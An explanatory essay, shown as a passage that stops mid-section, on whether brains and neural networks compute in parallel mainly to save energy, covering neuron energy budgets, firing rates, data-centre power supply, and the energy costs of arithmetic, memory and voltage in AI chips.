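# Energy as a constraint on neural networks and on brains

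## The claim about parallelism and energy, and the terms needed to test it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result. The design is loosely based on the brain, where roughly 80 billion nerve cells, or neurons, exchange electrical signals. Most of what people now call AI, including the language models behind chatbots, consists of such networks. In both brains and neural networks, many units work at the same time, which computer scientists call parallel computation. Serial computation takes one step after another.

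Brains and neural networks both use a good deal of energy. The human brain makes up less than 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its calories, according to *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022). *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) puts the brain's power consumption at about 20 watts. Most AI runs in data centres, whose electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025 while the world's total demand rose by 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

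One explanation of why brains and neural networks compute in parallel is that this mainly serves to save energy. This explanation raises the questions of whether parallelism helps neural networks mainly because it saves energy, and whether energy limits the development of AI the way it limits organisms.

The answers matter for how fast AI can grow and how far it can surpass brains. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on the physics of computing, argues that if the brain uses about a million times more energy than the practical limits of physics require, computer hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, but that if the brain is already near those limits, hardware would have little room to improve further.

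The word "mainly" makes the first question hard because parallel computation also gives answers sooner. A brain or a chip might be parallel for speed and save energy as a by-product. Published work tends to address only part of the claim. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), an overview of computing with lab-grown brain tissue, attributes the energy efficiency of living networks mainly to their parallel operation and to spiking, in which neurons signal in brief pulses and compute only when a pulse arrives. This explains where the efficiency comes from but not why brains became parallel. *Brain Efficiency* gives "probably energy efficiency" as the reason neurons are so slow, which concerns the speed of each unit more than the number of units. The closest thing to a direct argument comes from physics, and following it requires some terms.

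### Energy, power and operations

Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which something uses it. A watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain takes five hours to use. The kettle has a hundred times the brain's power, but the brain uses nearly five times as much energy in a day as the kettle uses in one boil.

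Public debate about AI is often about electric power. A joint venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank is building a computing campus, Stargate, in Abilene, Texas, which should draw 1.2 gigawatts (1.2 billion watts). Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, compares this with the peak load of 313,000 median American family homes. One gigawatt can power 750,000 American homes, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Gillett's comparison works out to about 3.8 kilowatts per home and Osmonbekov's to about 1.3, most likely because Gillett uses peak demand and Osmonbekov uses average demand. A grid has to be able to meet peak demand, even if people use much less electricity for the rest of the day.

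Much of the work that this energy powers in a neural network consists of one repeated step. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. With inputs of 2, 0 and 4 and weights of 0.5, 3 and 0.25, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Engineers call one multiplication plus its addition a multiply-accumulate, or an operation, so this unit needs three. A layer of 1,000 units that each receive 1,000 inputs has a million weights and needs a million operations.

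The nearest equivalent of a multiply-accumulate in a brain is a synaptic operation, in which one signal crosses one synapse, the connection between two neurons. By convention, people often count one synaptic operation as one multiply-accumulate. *Brain Efficiency* allows for anything from one simple operation to nearly ten, so every comparison of energy per operation between brains and chips is uncertain by about a factor of ten.

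A chip uses energy to do arithmetic, fetch weights from memory, and move results around. Moving the data often takes more energy than the arithmetic.

Training sets a network's weights. The computer runs the network on example data, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this many times. Inference runs the finished network with its weights fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training it used energy up front, and inference uses more with every answer. A brain doesn't separate training from inference as cleanly, because it learns while it works.

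Physics sets a floor under some of these costs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum of heat. To erase a bit is to reset it to a fixed value whatever it held before, so that nobody can work out the old value from the new one. The least heat that this can release, the Landauer limit, is

E = kT ln 2

where k is the Boltzmann constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

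### Serial and parallel computation

Suppose a computer has to add eight numbers. A single adding circuit needs seven steps. Four circuits can do it in three steps by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the four sums in pairs, then adding the last two sums. The serial depth of a calculation is the number of steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the one before. Here the serial depth is three, and using more circuits would not reduce it.

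Both machines perform seven additions. If an addition used the same energy in each, the parallel machine would save time but no energy. The claim about energy holds only if the parallel machine uses less energy for each operation or for moving data.

Computers can use less energy per operation when they run more slowly. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, calculated the least energy that ideal serial and parallel computers need to finish a job by a deadline. A computer can reach the Landauer limit only if it takes unlimited time. Any faster operation uses extra energy, which under the best possible control is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. Suppose a job has 1,000 operations and must finish in one second. A single processor has a millisecond for each operation, whereas 1,000 processors can each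 spend the full second on one. The single processor therefore uses 1,000 times as much extra energy per operation. If the job doubles in size and the deadline stays the same, the single processor's extra energy per operation also doubles, but the parallel computer can keep its extra energy per operation constant by doubling its number of processors.

This result applies to ideal machines. In real jobs some steps have to wait for others, and processors use energy to share out the work and collect the results. Konopik and colleagues found that steps that cannot run in parallel weaken the parallel computer's advantage, and that the overhead of coordination makes it less efficient than a serial computer for small jobs. It is still more efficient for large jobs unless the overhead grows very steeply with the number of processors. In their plain-language account, *Parallel computers are fundamentally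 more energy efficient than serial computers*, the researchers stress that the number of processors has to keep growing in proportion to the job, so avoiding runaway energy use means buying ever more processors.

In this model, parallelism saves energy only when the answer is needed soon, as in weather forecasting. If the lone processor has 1,000 seconds instead of one, it uses the same energy per operation as the 1,000 processors. Parallelism can be used to get the answer faster or to save energy, so it makes little sense to ask which is its main purpose without saying how soon the answer is needed.

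### Three things that go by the name of parallelism

That argument concerns hardware parallelism, in which many circuits or neurons work at the same time in place of one fast one. People who work on AI also use "parallelism" in two other senses, and the claim about energy may hold for one sense and fail for another.

Batching means processing many inputs together, so that the computer reads the network's weights from memory once for all of them. *Brain Efficiency* gives an example with a network the size of a brain, whose weights would fill about 10¹⁵ bits. The main memory of a large graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, is about three centimetres from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Moving all the weights that distance once would take almost 3,000 joules, or about 3 joules per input if 1,000 inputs are processed together. The saving comes from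 moving less data per input, so it would remain even if every circuit ran at the same speed as before. However, all 1,000 inputs must be ready together, so an early one may have to wait. A brain has only one stream of experience, so it can't batch inputs in this way. It also has less need to, since a synapse stores its weight where the brain uses it.

Developers spread one job over many chips when the network does not fit on one chip or when one chip would take too long. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a single 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but has far too little memory to hold it. About 1,000 GPUs could hold it, and they would have enough computing power to run 1,000 copies at once, which combines spreading with batching. The essay estimates that this would take about 1 kilowatt or less per copy, compared with the 10 watts it assumes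 for a human brain (half the usual figure). Spreading by itself tends to increase the energy used per answer, because the chips have to send one another numbers that would otherwise stay on a single chip.

### Three ways to be short of energy

The second question, whether energy limits AI as it limits organisms, has a similar ambiguity in the word "limits".

A physical constraint is set by the laws of nature, so spending more money can't remove it. For example, erasing a bit at body temperature takes any computer at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

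A cost constraint comes from the price of energy. A data centre that draws a steady megawatt uses 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $700,000 at an illustrative price of $80 per megawatt-hour. The owner can buy more electricity at any time, but has to decide whether the extra computing earns more than it costs. A higher price makes some uses of AI unprofitable but not others.

A supply constraint is a limit on how fast power can reach the machines. A firm may have the money, the chips and the building and still wait for a grid connection. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally do not connect customers whom they cannot reliably serve. Data centres may therefore wait years for full service, or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain. Gillett argues that America has enough electricity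 for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. A survey of data centre operators suggests that supply can be a more common concern than cost. TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* reports that 49% of them name the wait for a grid connection as a consideration in choosing a site, while 22% name the cost of electricity. The survey comes from AVK, which sells power equipment and has an interest in the subject, though the gap is wide.

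A bird short of food is most like the firm waiting for a connection, since it can gather only a limited number of joules a day. But the bird cannot borrow or switch itself off until supplies improve, so its brain has to run on less energy.

Experiments on mice show how a brain can save energy when food is scarce. Padamsey and colleagues restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they were down to 85% of their body weight, and then recorded from neurons in the part of the brain that handles vision. The neurons fired as often as those of well-fed mice, but used 29% less energy on the excitatory signals arriving from other neurons. They also became less selective about the angle of lines on a screen, with responses 32% broader, and the mice were worse at telling similar images apart. Extra leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, reversed this loss of precision,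 and the mice had eaten their fill before each recording. This suggests that the brain was saving energy in response to a signal about the body's reserves, not because it had run out of fuel. The finding may not hold for all mice, because a later study by the same group, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, reports that the brain's resilience to food shortage depends on sex.

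Some animals give up whole functions when food is scarce. Padamsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which underfed fruit flies shut down the neural pathways that form long-term memories. When the experimenters switched those pathways back on, the flies could form memories again, but fewer of them survived.

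## Where a brain's energy goes, and why its neurons are slow and many

The underfed mice saved energy on the signals that reached their neurons, which are among the brain's largest uses of energy. Whether energy explains why brains have so many neurons, and why each one is so slow, depends on how much energy a signal uses and how much the brain has available.

### How much power a brain uses

The usual figure of 20 watts for the brain's power use comes from the rate at which it burns glucose, the blood sugar that is almost its only fuel. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites an estimate that a young adult's brain uses 77 milligrams of glucose a minute. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so the brain uses about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly lower figure,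 about 17 watts. It also reports that the brain accounts for a fifth of the body's resting energy use in adults and can account for half in early childhood.

Researchers can see which parts of the brain use the most fuel by injecting a radioactive molecule similar to glucose. Brain cells take it up but cannot fully break it down, so it collects in the most active regions, where a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner detects its radiation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures energy use less directly, by tracking changes in the blood's oxygen.

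These methods show that thinking hard barely changes the total. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed the imaging studies and concluded that effortful, goal-directed thought adds only about 5% to the brain's resting energy use. *The restless brain* reports that the increase is often less than 5%, and credits the first such observation to the physiologists Louis Sokoloff and Seymour Kety and their colleagues, more than 50 years earlier. Single regions change much more. Lennie cites studies in which the visual part of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) used about 50% more glucose when people went from darkness to a rich flickering pattern. Regions that are busy at rest use less during a task, which offsets some of the increase.

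Even 5% could matter to an animal short of food. Zahid Padamsey, who led the mouse experiments, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* that 20 days of constant effort would use an extra day's worth of the brain's energy. Still, a brain cannot save much by resting, so most of its savings have to come from how its neurons work all the time.

### What one signal costs

Cells use glucose to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a small molecule that directly powers most of their work. Roughly half of the energy in glucose ends up in ATP and the rest becomes heat, so a 20-watt brain runs on about 10 watts of ATP. Each ATP molecule supplies about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

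A neuron uses ATP even when it is silent. It keeps more sodium outside its membrane than inside, and more potassium inside than outside, which helps hold a voltage of about 0.07 volts across the membrane. Sodium keeps leaking in, and pumps in the membrane push it back out, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions. Lennie estimates that a human cortical neuron uses 860 million ATP molecules a second in this way.

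The neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief swing of about 0.1 volts in the voltage across its membrane. Channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in, then other channels let potassium out and the voltage falls back. The swing opens channels in the next stretch of membrane, so the spike travels along the axon, the thin fibre that carries the neuron's output. The pumps then have to remove the sodium.

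The amount of sodium depends on the area of the membrane. Lennie's average human cortical neuron has 100 millimetres of axon inside the cortex, with a diameter of 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), which gives about 94,000 square micrometres of membrane. Changing the voltage by 0.1 volts takes at least 6,200 sodium ions per square micrometre, or about 590 million ions. Pumping them out again takes about 200 million ATP molecules. Early energy budgets multiplied this minimum by four, because the sodium and potassium currents overlap and partly cancel each other in the squid's giant axon. The result is almost 800 million ATP molecules, which matches Lennie's figure for the axon. The spike also spreads into the cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, which brings the total for the spike itself to 920 million.

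At the synapses, the spike lets calcium in, which can make the axon release a packet of glutamate, the chemical most cortical neurons use to signal. Lennie assumes that a neuron has 17,500 output synapses and that half of them release a packet after each spike. Releasing the packets, then collecting and recycling the glutamate, takes about 210 million ATP molecules.

Glutamate opens channels in the receiving cells, sodium flows in, and those cells have to pump it out. This is the largest use of energy, at 1.2 billion ATP molecules per spike, or about 140,000 for each packet of glutamate released.

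Lennie estimated that one spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules in total, as much as the same neuron uses in nearly three seconds without firing. That is only about 0.2 billionths of a joule, but the human cortex has about 19 billion neurons, and upkeep and resting voltages leave little ATP for spikes. Dividing that remainder by the ATP each spike uses, Lennie found that the average neuron can fire only 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

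Later work has lowered estimates of the energy a spike uses. Lennie relied on *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001), which estimated that spikes take 47% of the signalling energy in a rodent's cortex and the currents in receiving cells 34%. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) replaced the squid's factor of four with 1.24, which others had measured in mammalian cortical neurons. The share of spikes fell to 21%, while that of receiving cells rose to 50% and that of resting voltages to 20%. Padamsey also puts the chance that a synapse releases its packet at only 20%. With both changes, Lennie's spike would use less than 1 billion ATP molecules and the average human neuron could fire about 0.4 times a second, still well below the four spikes a second that the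 rodent estimates assume.

A recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, suggests that the budgets may underestimate the energy used to recycle packets at the synapse. Some of the brain's energy is not used for signalling. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one process after another in slices of young rat brain and measured how much the tissue's oxygen use fell. Constantly rebuilding the cells' internal skeleton and making fats used a lot of energy, while making proteins used little. They write that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly on processing information. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports a signalling share nearer four fifths. Such estimates differ partly because Howarth and colleagues count the energy used to maintain the resting voltage as signalling,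 while Jamadar and colleagues do not.

### Carrying signals and computing with them

The budgets so far sort energy by what happens in a cell. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, sorted it by purpose, into communication and computation. Communication carries a signal from one place to another unchanged, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation turns inputs into a new output.

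Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as making an estimate from its inputs and expressing it in the length of the gap between two spikes. They count as computation the ATP a neuron needs to undo the excitatory currents that flow into it during that gap. They count as communication the ATP used to maintain resting voltages in axons, fire spikes and recycle packets of neurotransmitter. By this count, computation in the whole human cortex uses about 0.1 watts of ATP, and communication uses 35 times as much, or 3.5 watts. Growing and remodelling synapses takes a further 27% of the cortex's energy.

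The ratio of 35 depends heavily on how communication and computation are defined. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) put communication at 99.998% of a neuron's energy use, which would be a ratio of about 50,000. But Howarth and colleagues attribute half of the cortex's signalling energy to currents in receiving cells, and if all of that counted as computation, the ratio would be about one. So the evidence supports a weaker claim, that a cortex uses at least as much energy to move signals as to combine them.

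Every extra neuron needs an axon and synapses, which take energy to maintain and use. Splitting a job among more neurons therefore saves energy only if it reduces the energy used per bit of information by more than the extra wiring adds. In Levy and Calvert's model, a cortical neuron gets the most bits per joule when about 2,000 of its inputs succeed in delivering a signal, which is close to the number they derived from anatomical data.

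### Why many slow neurons can be cheaper than a few fast ones

A spike carries more information to the receiving cell when it is harder to predict. It carries none if the neuron fires at every opportunity, but a lot if the neuron fires only once in a hundred. Because every spike uses about the same amount of energy, rare spikes carry more information per unit of energy.

According to Padamsey, a neuron can fire at most about 500 times a second and could send the most information at about 250. It sends the most information per ATP molecule at a rate below 10, and the average neuron fires about four times a second.

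A small calculation shows where such numbers come from. Divide each second into 500 slots of two milliseconds, each of which holds either one spike or none. If the chance of a spike in a slot is p, the slot can carry at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is largest, at one bit, when p is one half, which is why 250 spikes a second sends the most. At four spikes a second, p is 0.008 and a slot carries only 0.067 bits, but the neuron sends 8.4 bits per spike instead of 2. Take Lennie's costs of 860 million ATP molecules for each second of rest and 2.4 billion for each spike:

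| Spikes per second | Bits per second | ATP per second (billions) | ATP per bit (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 19 | 5.7 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 34 | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 71 | 25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 361 | 241 | 0.67 |
| 250 | 500 | 601 | 1.20 |

Suppose a brain has to send 500 bits a second. One neuron firing 250 times a second can do it using 601 billion ATP molecules a second. Fifteen neurons each firing four times a second can do it using 157 billion, about a quarter as much. Later corrections lower the estimated energy of a spike, which raises the most efficient firing rate from about two spikes a second to about five, but the fast neuron still uses more than three times as much energy per bit.

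Real neurons do worse than this, because they are noisy and cannot time every spike to within two milliseconds. The saving also requires the fifteen neurons to send different information. If they all repeat the same message, most of the energy is wasted.

Below a certain firing rate, firing more slowly raises the energy used per bit, because neurons use energy even when they are silent. At 0.16 spikes a second, Lennie's estimate of the human average, a bit takes twice as much energy as at two spikes a second. If that estimate is right, efficiency per bit can't be the only reason human neurons fire so slowly. The brain's total energy supply may be too small for all of them to fire at the most efficient rate, or much of the cortex may be in reserve for tasks that need it.

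Thick axons also increase the energy used per bit. In an axon without myelin, the fatty insulation around many long fibres, the energy a spike uses is proportional to the axon's surface area. Doubling the diameter from 0.3 to 0.6 micrometres doubles the ATP per spike and quadruples the space the axon takes up. A spike in the thicker axon carries no more information, but it arrives sooner. Speed in these axons grows only with the square root of the diameter, so sending a spike twice as fast takes an axon four times as thick and four times the energy. Large cells also use more energy because they have more surface area. In the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, Howarth and colleagues estimate that a big Purkinje cell uses 62 times as much ATP per second as a tiny granule cell.

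The same trade-off applies to how many neurons should be active at once. Lennie draws on a 1996 analysis by William Levy and Robert Baxter, who showed that the more energy a spike uses compared with silence, the smaller the share of neurons that should be active. Suppose a group of neurons has to tell 128 pictures apart, and an active neuron uses 100 units of energy while a silent one uses 1. Seven neurons are enough if any combination can be active, since 2⁷ is 128. On average half of them are active, which uses about 354 units. Seventeen neurons with exactly two active at a time can form 136 pairs, and they use only 215 units. With 128 neurons, one for each picture, the total rises to 227 units, because the 127 silent neurons together use more energy than the active one. By Lennie's estimates, an active neuron uses more than 100 times as much energy as a resting one, and the most efficient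 share of active neurons is about 3%.

These results give good reason to think that energy favours brains with many slow neurons. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin develop the argument into general rules in their book *Principles of Neural Design*. *Neurobiology as Information Physics* (2016) quotes one of these rules as "send only what is needed".

In the cerebellum's cortex, each granule cell uses little energy, but there are 274 of them for every Purkinje cell. Together, granule cells use 67% of the cortex's signalling energy, while Purkinje cells use 15%. More than half of the cortex's signalling energy goes to maintaining resting voltages. Having many small units is therefore not enough to keep a brain's energy use low, though fewer, larger cells would not necessarily do the same work with less energy.

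### Food and the number of neurons

A 20-watt brain needs about 410 kilocalories a day. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%, although neuroscientists had usually assumed that larger brains have larger neurons that each use more energy. A brain's energy use is therefore roughly proportional to its number of neurons, at about 5 kilocalories a day per billion neurons in humans.

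The energy each spike uses may be one reason human neurons fire so rarely. Lennie estimates that a spike in the human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in the rat cortex, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses. If human and rat neurons each get about the same amount of energy, a human neuron can fire fewer spikes.

An animal has to eat more for every neuron it adds. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel modelled this for primates in 2012. In their model, the calories a primate can gather in an hour rise with its body mass to the power of 0.526, while the energy its body needs rises faster, with mass to the power of roughly 0.75. A primate ten times as heavy therefore needs about 1.7 times as many hours of feeding, even without any extra neurons. Feeding time is limited, so a large ape on raw food can support a big body or a brain with many neurons,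 but not both. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel proposed that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which gets more calories out of food.

*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the model's main assumption. The figure 0.526 comes from ten non-human primates that live mostly on plants and fruit, and the model makes no allowance for a diet with more meat and fat. The paper instead treats calories per hour as a quantity that need not depend on body mass, so an ancestor that became better at finding rich food could support more neurons without cooking. Both sides accept that more neurons require more food, but they disagree about how hard it was to get.

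An older idea is that the body freed up energy for the brain by shrinking something else. The human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, the two species use similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight. The anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis in 1995. They suggested that a better diet allowed our ancestors' gut, which also uses a lot of energy, to shrink, and that the energy saved went to the brain.

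The evidence for the expensive tissue hypothesis is mixed. When Ana Navarrete and colleagues re-examined the original data, they did not find the trade-off between brain and gut size. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* cites a study of small mammals that did not find it either. Bats with larger brains tend to have smaller testes, which also use a lot of energy, but that pattern does not hold for mammals in general. Studies of fish provide better support. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that cichlids in Lake Tanganyika with larger brains have shorter guts, and an experiment with guppies found a similar trade-off. But a fish's brain uses a much smaller share of its energy than a human's does, so these studies are weak evidence of how our ancestors met the energy needs of larger brains.

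A body can also support a larger brain by taking in more energy overall, which *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes as a partly complementary route. Finding no trade-off between brain and gut size would therefore count against Aiello and Wheeler's explanation, but it would not show that energy was unimportant.

Even strong evidence that food limited brain size would not show that brains are parallel in order to save energy. If each neuron needs a roughly fixed amount of energy, scarce food is a reason to have fewer neurons. The argument for many slow neurons is that they use less energy to send a given amount of information, and studies of diet and brain size do not test that.

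### What else makes neurons slow

Ion channels, as well as energy, limit how fast neurons can fire. The channels that produce a spike take around a millisecond to open and close, and the sodium channels then need time to recover before they can open again. Even with ample energy, no neuron can fire much more than about 500 times a second, whereas a modern processor's clock ticks billions of times a second.

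Energy and cell biology together also limit a neuron's speed. A cell membrane stores charge, so its voltage takes time to respond to an input, typically 10 milliseconds or more in the cortex. Keeping twice as many channels open would let a neuron respond about twice as fast, but twice as much sodium would leak in and its pumps would use about twice as much ATP. In the abstract of a 2014 talk, *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?*, Laughlin says more generally that many constraints on energy efficiency are inescapable because they come from cell biology and the theory of communication.

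Energy explains well why a neuron fires about four times a second, roughly 60 times less often than the 250 spikes a second at which it could send the most information. It does much less to explain why neurons are millions of times slower than processor clocks, since they would be limited to 500 spikes a second even with unlimited energy.

That limit is a reason, unrelated to saving energy, for a brain to have many neurons. If each step takes about 10 milliseconds, an animal that has to react within 200 milliseconds has time for only about 20 steps in a row. A computation that needs more operations than that has to spread them over many neurons working at once.

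## Where a chip's energy goes, and why many slow circuits use less than one fast one

A brain needs a great many neurons to do much, because each one is slow. Transistors, the electrical switches that make up a chip, take only about 100 trillionths of a second to switch. Yet the GPUs that run most neural networks also spread the work over thousands of arithmetic circuits, and their clocks run at less than half the speed of a fast desktop processor's. Energy is a large part of the reason, though the mechanism differs from the one in neurons.

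### What uses the energy

A chip represents a bit as a voltage on a small piece of circuit, high for 1 and low for 0. Changing the bit means moving electric charge on or off that piece of circuit. Its capacitance, C, is the amount of charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. Each change between 0 and 1 turns

E = ½CV²

joules into heat, where V is the supply voltage.

The formula explains why moving a number can use far more energy than multiplying it. A wire's capacitance grows with its length, at roughly 0.2 picofarads (trillionths of a farad, the unit of capacitance) per millimetre. A wire that crosses a large chip is about 20 millimetres long, so it has a capacitance of about 4 picofarads. At 0.75 volts, each change of the bit on that wire uses ½ × 4 × 0.75², or about 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A random bit differs from the one before it half the time, so sending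 a bit across the chip takes a little under 0.6 picojoules on average. That is close to the 0.6 picojoules that *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives in its list of typical energy costs. (CMOS is the standard way of building chips.) Multiplying that list's costs per bit by 16 gives the energy needed to handle one 16-bit number:

| Step | Picojoules | Relative to one multiplication |
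|---|---|---|
| One multiplication or addition | 0.15 | 1 |
| Sending the number across the chip | 9.6 | 64 |
| Reading it from main memory | 80 | 530 |
| Sending it to another chip | 16–160 | 110–1,070 |

Main memory, or DRAM, sits on separate chips. To avoid using it, processors keep copies of the numbers they need most in small on-chip memories called caches. Reading from a larger memory takes more energy because the wires inside it are longer.

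The computer engineer Mark Horowitz popularized the comparison between the energy used for arithmetic and for memory access in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014). The paper gives rough energy figures for 45-nanometre chips, which entered mass production around 2008. A multiply-accumulate on 32-bit numbers took about 4.6 picojoules. Reading one 32-bit number took about 5 picojoules from an 8-kilobyte cache, 50 from a 1-megabyte cache and 650 to 1,300 from DRAM.

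Arithmetic and memory access both use less energy now than they did then. Horowitz's figure for a 16-bit multiply-accumulate was 1.5 picojoules, and the figure implied by the 2023 list is 0.3. Reading a bit from DRAM took 20 to 40 picojoules and now takes about 5. Because both energies fell by similar factors, fetching a number from main memory still uses a few hundred times as much energy as computing with it.

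Researchers still use Horowitz's old figures to estimate how much energy new designs would save. In *NAVIR*, Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026) multiplied these figures by the number of operations in a speech-recognition network and estimated that a version that computes with spikes would use one-thirteenth as much energy as an ordinary one. Such estimates include the energy used for arithmetic but not for moving data.

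Processors also use energy to fetch and decode instructions. In one simple processor, this took 119 picojoules per instruction, while the arithmetic itself took 10. The processor fetched 1.7 instructions for every useful one, so about 95% of the energy used for instructions and arithmetic went to instructions. A GPU spreads this overhead by having one instruction drive many arithmetic circuits at once. If the 119 picojoules were shared among 64 operations, each operation's share would be under 2 picojoules. This second way for parallel hardware to save energy works at any clock speed.

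The overhead helps explain why general-purpose processors (CPUs) use more energy per operation than AI chips. King and Leleu (2026), in *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks*, estimate that a multiply-accumulate takes 91.7 picojoules on an Intel server CPU and 0.89 on Nvidia's B200, a GPU announced in 2024. The CPU figure is for 32-bit numbers and the GPU figure for 16-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of about three by Horowitz's energy figures. The remaining factor of more than 30 comes mostly from how the chips are organised.

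The B200 figure allows a rough breakdown of a modern AI chip's energy use. It matches the chip's rated power, 1,000 watts, divided by its peak rate of 1,125 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second. At 0.3 picojoules each, the multiply-accumulates would take about 340 watts. The B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, which would take about 320 watts at 5 picojoules per bit. That leaves about 340 watts for on-chip wires, caches, control and leakage. The energies per operation and per bit come from a mix of chips, so each share could easily be wrong by half, but arithmetic clearly takes well under the whole.

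These shares assume that the memory and the arithmetic circuits both run at full speed, but memory traffic varies from job to job. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Reading them all once from DRAM uses about 14 joules, while one multiply-accumulate for each weight uses about 0.16 joules on a B200. Running the network for one input at a time would therefore use nearly 90 times as much energy to read the weights as to do the arithmetic, which is why operators use each read for a batch of inputs.

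Making arithmetic more efficient saves little when memory uses most of the energy. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) reports that for most programs on ordinary processors, the memory system uses more energy than the processor. If memory uses 60% of the total, even arithmetic that used no energy would cut the total by at most 40%. The paper concludes that specialised circuits save a lot of energy only when main memory is idle most of the time, a state it calls dark memory.

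### Shorter numbers

Using fewer bits per number reduces the energy needed for both arithmetic and memory reads. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers works like long multiplication by hand, with 32 rows of 32 digits to add up, or 1,024 small steps. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 8 rows of 8, or 64 steps, a sixteenth as many. Horowitz's energy figures have almost exactly this ratio, at 3.1 picojoules for the 32-bit multiplication and 0.2 for the 8-bit one. Using fewer bits saves less on additions and memory reads, because their energy is roughly proportional to the number of bits.

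Neural networks tolerate short numbers well because each result sums many products, so small rounding errors partly cancel out. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and 8-bit, and to 4-bit for some inference. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) reports that training mostly in 16-bit numbers often doubles the work Nvidia's GPUs do per joule compared with 32-bit numbers, and that early experiments with 8-bit training suggest a gain of three to four times.

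On the B200, halving the length of the numbers doubles the peak rate at the same rated power. At that rate and power, a multiply-accumulate takes about 0.89 picojoules with 16-bit numbers, 0.44 with 8-bit and 0.22 with 4-bit. Reading GPT-3's weights from DRAM would take 14 joules at 16 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits. An energy figure for an AI chip is hard to interpret without the number length, and an improvement between generations can come partly from shorter numbers as well as better circuits.

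### Why a slower circuit uses less energy

Running a circuit at half speed doesn't by itself save energy per operation. The switching energy, ½CV², doesn't depend on clock speed, so a circuit doing the same work at the same voltage draws half the power for twice as long and releases the same heat.

The saving comes from the voltage. A transistor conducts well only when the supply voltage is above its threshold voltage, V_t, and the current it passes grows steeply with the difference. A higher voltage therefore moves charge faster and lets the clock run faster. To a good approximation, the time a circuit needs for one step is proportional to

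V / (V − V_t)²

In a circuit with a 1-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, lowering the supply to 0.7 volts makes each step take 2.1 times as long but cuts the energy per step to 0.49 (0.7²) times its original value.

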